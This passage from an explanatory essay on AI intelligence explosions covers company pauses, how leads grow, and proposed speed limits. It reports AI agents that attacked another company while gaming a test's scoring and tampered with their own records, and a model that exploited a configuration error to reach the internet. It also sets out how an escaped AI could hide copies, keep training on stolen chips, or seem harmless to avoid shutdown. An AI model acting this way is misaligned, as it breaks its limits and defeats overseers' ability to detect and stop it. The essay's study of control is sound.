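The agents were not building a successor, so the incident involved no runaway improvement. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked, and OpenAI likewise says they were trying to complete its evaluations. According to Axios, OpenAI also found that its training may have accidentally reinforced such behaviour, since agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. The incident supports the argument about instrumental goals, because the ordinary aim of doing well on a test was enough to lead the agents to attack another company.

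OpenAI could contain the agents once it knew what they were doing. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a failure to intervene needs an explanation separate from whatever caused the harm. The July attack is good evidence that agents can cause harm nobody intended and that a company can be slow to notice, but not that people would be unable to stop them after noticing.

### What is a four-month lead worth?

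People who notice an acceleration may still let it continue because they fear what a rival would do with the lead. At the extreme, they fear that the rival would gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage and dominate the world.

Suppose company A is four months ahead of company B when it automates its research and begins to progress ten times as fast. B takes four months to reach the same point, and in that time A makes 4 × 10 = 40 months of ordinary progress. Even if B then accelerates just as sharply, it remains 40 months of ordinary progress behind, slightly more than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

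B might accelerate sooner if it copied or stole A's methods, or later if it had too few chips. In general, if A starts L months ahead, progresses s times as fast, and B follows after T months, the gap grows to

L + (s − 1) × T

months of ordinary progress. The table shows the gap for a starting lead of four months.

| B accelerates after | Gap if research goes 3 times as fast | Gap if research goes 10 times as fast |
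|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months | 13 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 40 months |
| 12 months | 28 months | 112 months |

How quickly A's methods spread therefore matters much more than the size of its original lead. AI methods have spread quickly so far. In a May 2026 analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, Edwards and Emberson put open models, whose weights anyone can download, four months behind the best closed models. If that continued, nobody would stay far ahead for long, and Chan and colleagues think the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power.

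But the lag could easily grow during an acceleration. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. If a company keeps its best model to itself for four months, open models will be about eight months behind what it uses internally. Rivals also learn by studying published models, which they couldn't do if the leader stopped publishing.

Even a gap of 40 months might not be decisive. A country with GPT-4 could not have used it to rule the world while everyone else had GPT-3. The same gap between much more capable systems could matter more, especially where software alone can do damage. Chan and colleagues think a state might turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. They add that rivals who saw this coming might threaten to attack first, or do so. A lead could then cause a war even if it would never have allowed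 anyone to dominate the world.

### The pauses of 2026

Despite this pressure, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward phase of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that smaller runs then resumed while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI started that run on August 28.

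In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart about three weeks later, on October 23, the date given in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company now bars internet access while it trains its most capable models.

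During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems. They found several, which the company says it closed. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a harder route. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

Anthropic's pause was still in effect in early December. The company has postponed the first phase of training its next model from November until January at the earliest, and says it will wait longer if the model's safeguards are not ready by then. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has found and fixed over 18,000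 security problems, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes.

A Tech Trenches blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because the company is the only source for both the old date and the new one. It also notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and that the company kept releasing products. The writer still believes Anthropic moved something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could settle such doubts, and Amodei calls them the key step in verifying any promise to slow down.

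These pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work and survive. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, but it kept competing and released new models in November. But none of the pauses tested whether people could stop an intelligence explosion. Each company chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to start again, and much of its research went on throughout.

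### How long can the leader afford to wait?

If a company with a four-month lead stops while its rival keeps going at the ordinary pace, the rival catches up in four months. A six-week pause uses up about a third of the lead.

Amodei hopes that slowing down could give safety research an extra year or two. A four-month lead is too short to allow that, so rivals would have to slow down too. His plan calls for common limits among companies in democratic countries and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports to China. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes it can be built safely.

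In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause AI R&D as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

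The disagreement is mostly about how close anyone is to making a superintelligence safe. If another year or two of work would be enough, a modest slowdown might succeed. If it would take ten years, a country's lead alone would not give it enough time, and Lifland is right that a deal would probably be necessary.

Rivals can more easily agree to stop if each would rather stop than win, because they then need only proof that everyone else has stopped. If each would rather win, somebody also has to punish those who keep going. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI R&D through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. Fortune (2026) reports that their letter stressed the need to verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to every company at the same time. Some experts compare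 this to nuclear arms control, although a software experiment inside an existing data centre is much harder to see than a missile.

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He admitted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. The US government has since backed outside auditors in a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. It has also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither agreement limits the speed of research.

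Stricter rules also face political resistance. In 2025 some American politicians tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws without putting a federal law in their place, and the argument continues. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on this but criticises his wider strategy. Amodei says Anthropic's lead helps it persuade other companies to adopt better safety practices, but he concedes that it also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the benefit doesn't justify the harm, because the strategy encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence while the safety practices remain inadequate.

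Governments could also misuse the power to slow AI down. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules might let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

### Would a speed limit work?

One of Amodei's proposals is to delay the feedback loop. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. He wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. The effect depends on how long a round of improvement would otherwise take.

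| Round without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 104 days | 180 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |
| 7 days | 21 days | 97 days |

A 14-day wait per round would hardly matter at today's pace, but it would triple the length of a week-long round. However capable the AI became, it could complete at most 26 rounds a year with a 14-day wait, and at most four with a 90-day wait. By Ord's reasoning, that rules out growth to infinity, though even four rounds could bring enormous gains.

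The rule also has gaps. The previous model can continue its research during the wait, and safety work is exempt. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. A law with outside inspectors would be stronger, but it would apply only in countries that adopted it.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed a different limit, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improved, and companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. This would require a reliable way to measure the abilities of AI far more capable than people, but METR's time-horizon measure already lacks hard enough tasks.

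### Could the AI prevent people from stopping it?

Turing's idea of turning off the power still has some merit, because today's AI depends on electricity that people supply. It runs in buildings that people own, technicians replace its failed parts, and its chips come from factories that need thousands of skilled workers. Humans never depended on gorillas in this way. An AI that got rid of people tomorrow would probably soon lose its electricity, so even a hostile one would have a reason to keep people alive and working.

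Governments can already use this hold over AI companies. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks as a result. The order was about national security rather than runaway AI, and Anthropic obeyed it, but the government took two of the world's most advanced models out of use without having to cut their power.

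This hold would be weaker if copies of a model got out. A model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, would fit on two servers with eight H100 chips each. Those servers could be almost anywhere, and people might never be sure they had found every copy.

It would be much harder for an escaped AI to keep improving. If a training run needs 100,000 chips for three months, the same run on 1,000 stolen chips would take 25 years. People could therefore end an intelligence explosion by shutting down the large data centres, without getting rid of the AI it had already produced. But a shutdown would achieve much less near the end of an explosion than at the beginning, because better software would have made training more efficient. After a thousandfold gain in training efficiency, the same 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in about nine days.

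Amodei fears a less extreme outcome, in which a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the July attack, but more capable, takes over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thinks this could happen within 6 to 12 months of his September essay and cause up to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is a guess. Ordinary computers are poorly suited to training large models, so such a network could do great harm without being able to improve itself.

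People might also become unwilling to use the off switch. If hospitals, banks and power companies depended on a model, switching it off could kill people, and officials would hesitate unless they were sure that leaving it on was worse. Sienicki and Sienicki say that handing work over to AI doesn't by itself mean a permanent loss of control. People can keep the right to decide, maintain alternatives to the AI, and preserve institutions that can reverse the arrangement. But these measures cost money, and a company under pressure from competitors may see little reason to pay for a backup it might never need.

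Robots could eventually do the physical work as well. Once they could run power stations, repair data centres and make chips without human help, an AI would no longer need people. Physical work is probably one of the last kinds of work AI will take over, so people would keep this advantage for longer if the explosion came from software alone.

Until then, an AI whose aims conflicted with people's would do better to seem harmless than to fight. The July agents' attempts to tamper with their records were a crude version of this. People can cut the power to a system, but they have little reason to if it seems to be working well. They may have to act on partial evidence, which is easier if they can stop one activity without stopping everything. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments, AI companies and data centre operators to agree on emergency procedures in advance, including ways to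 pause particular AI research jobs. An official who suspected a problem could then halt the research without shutting down a hospital's computers.
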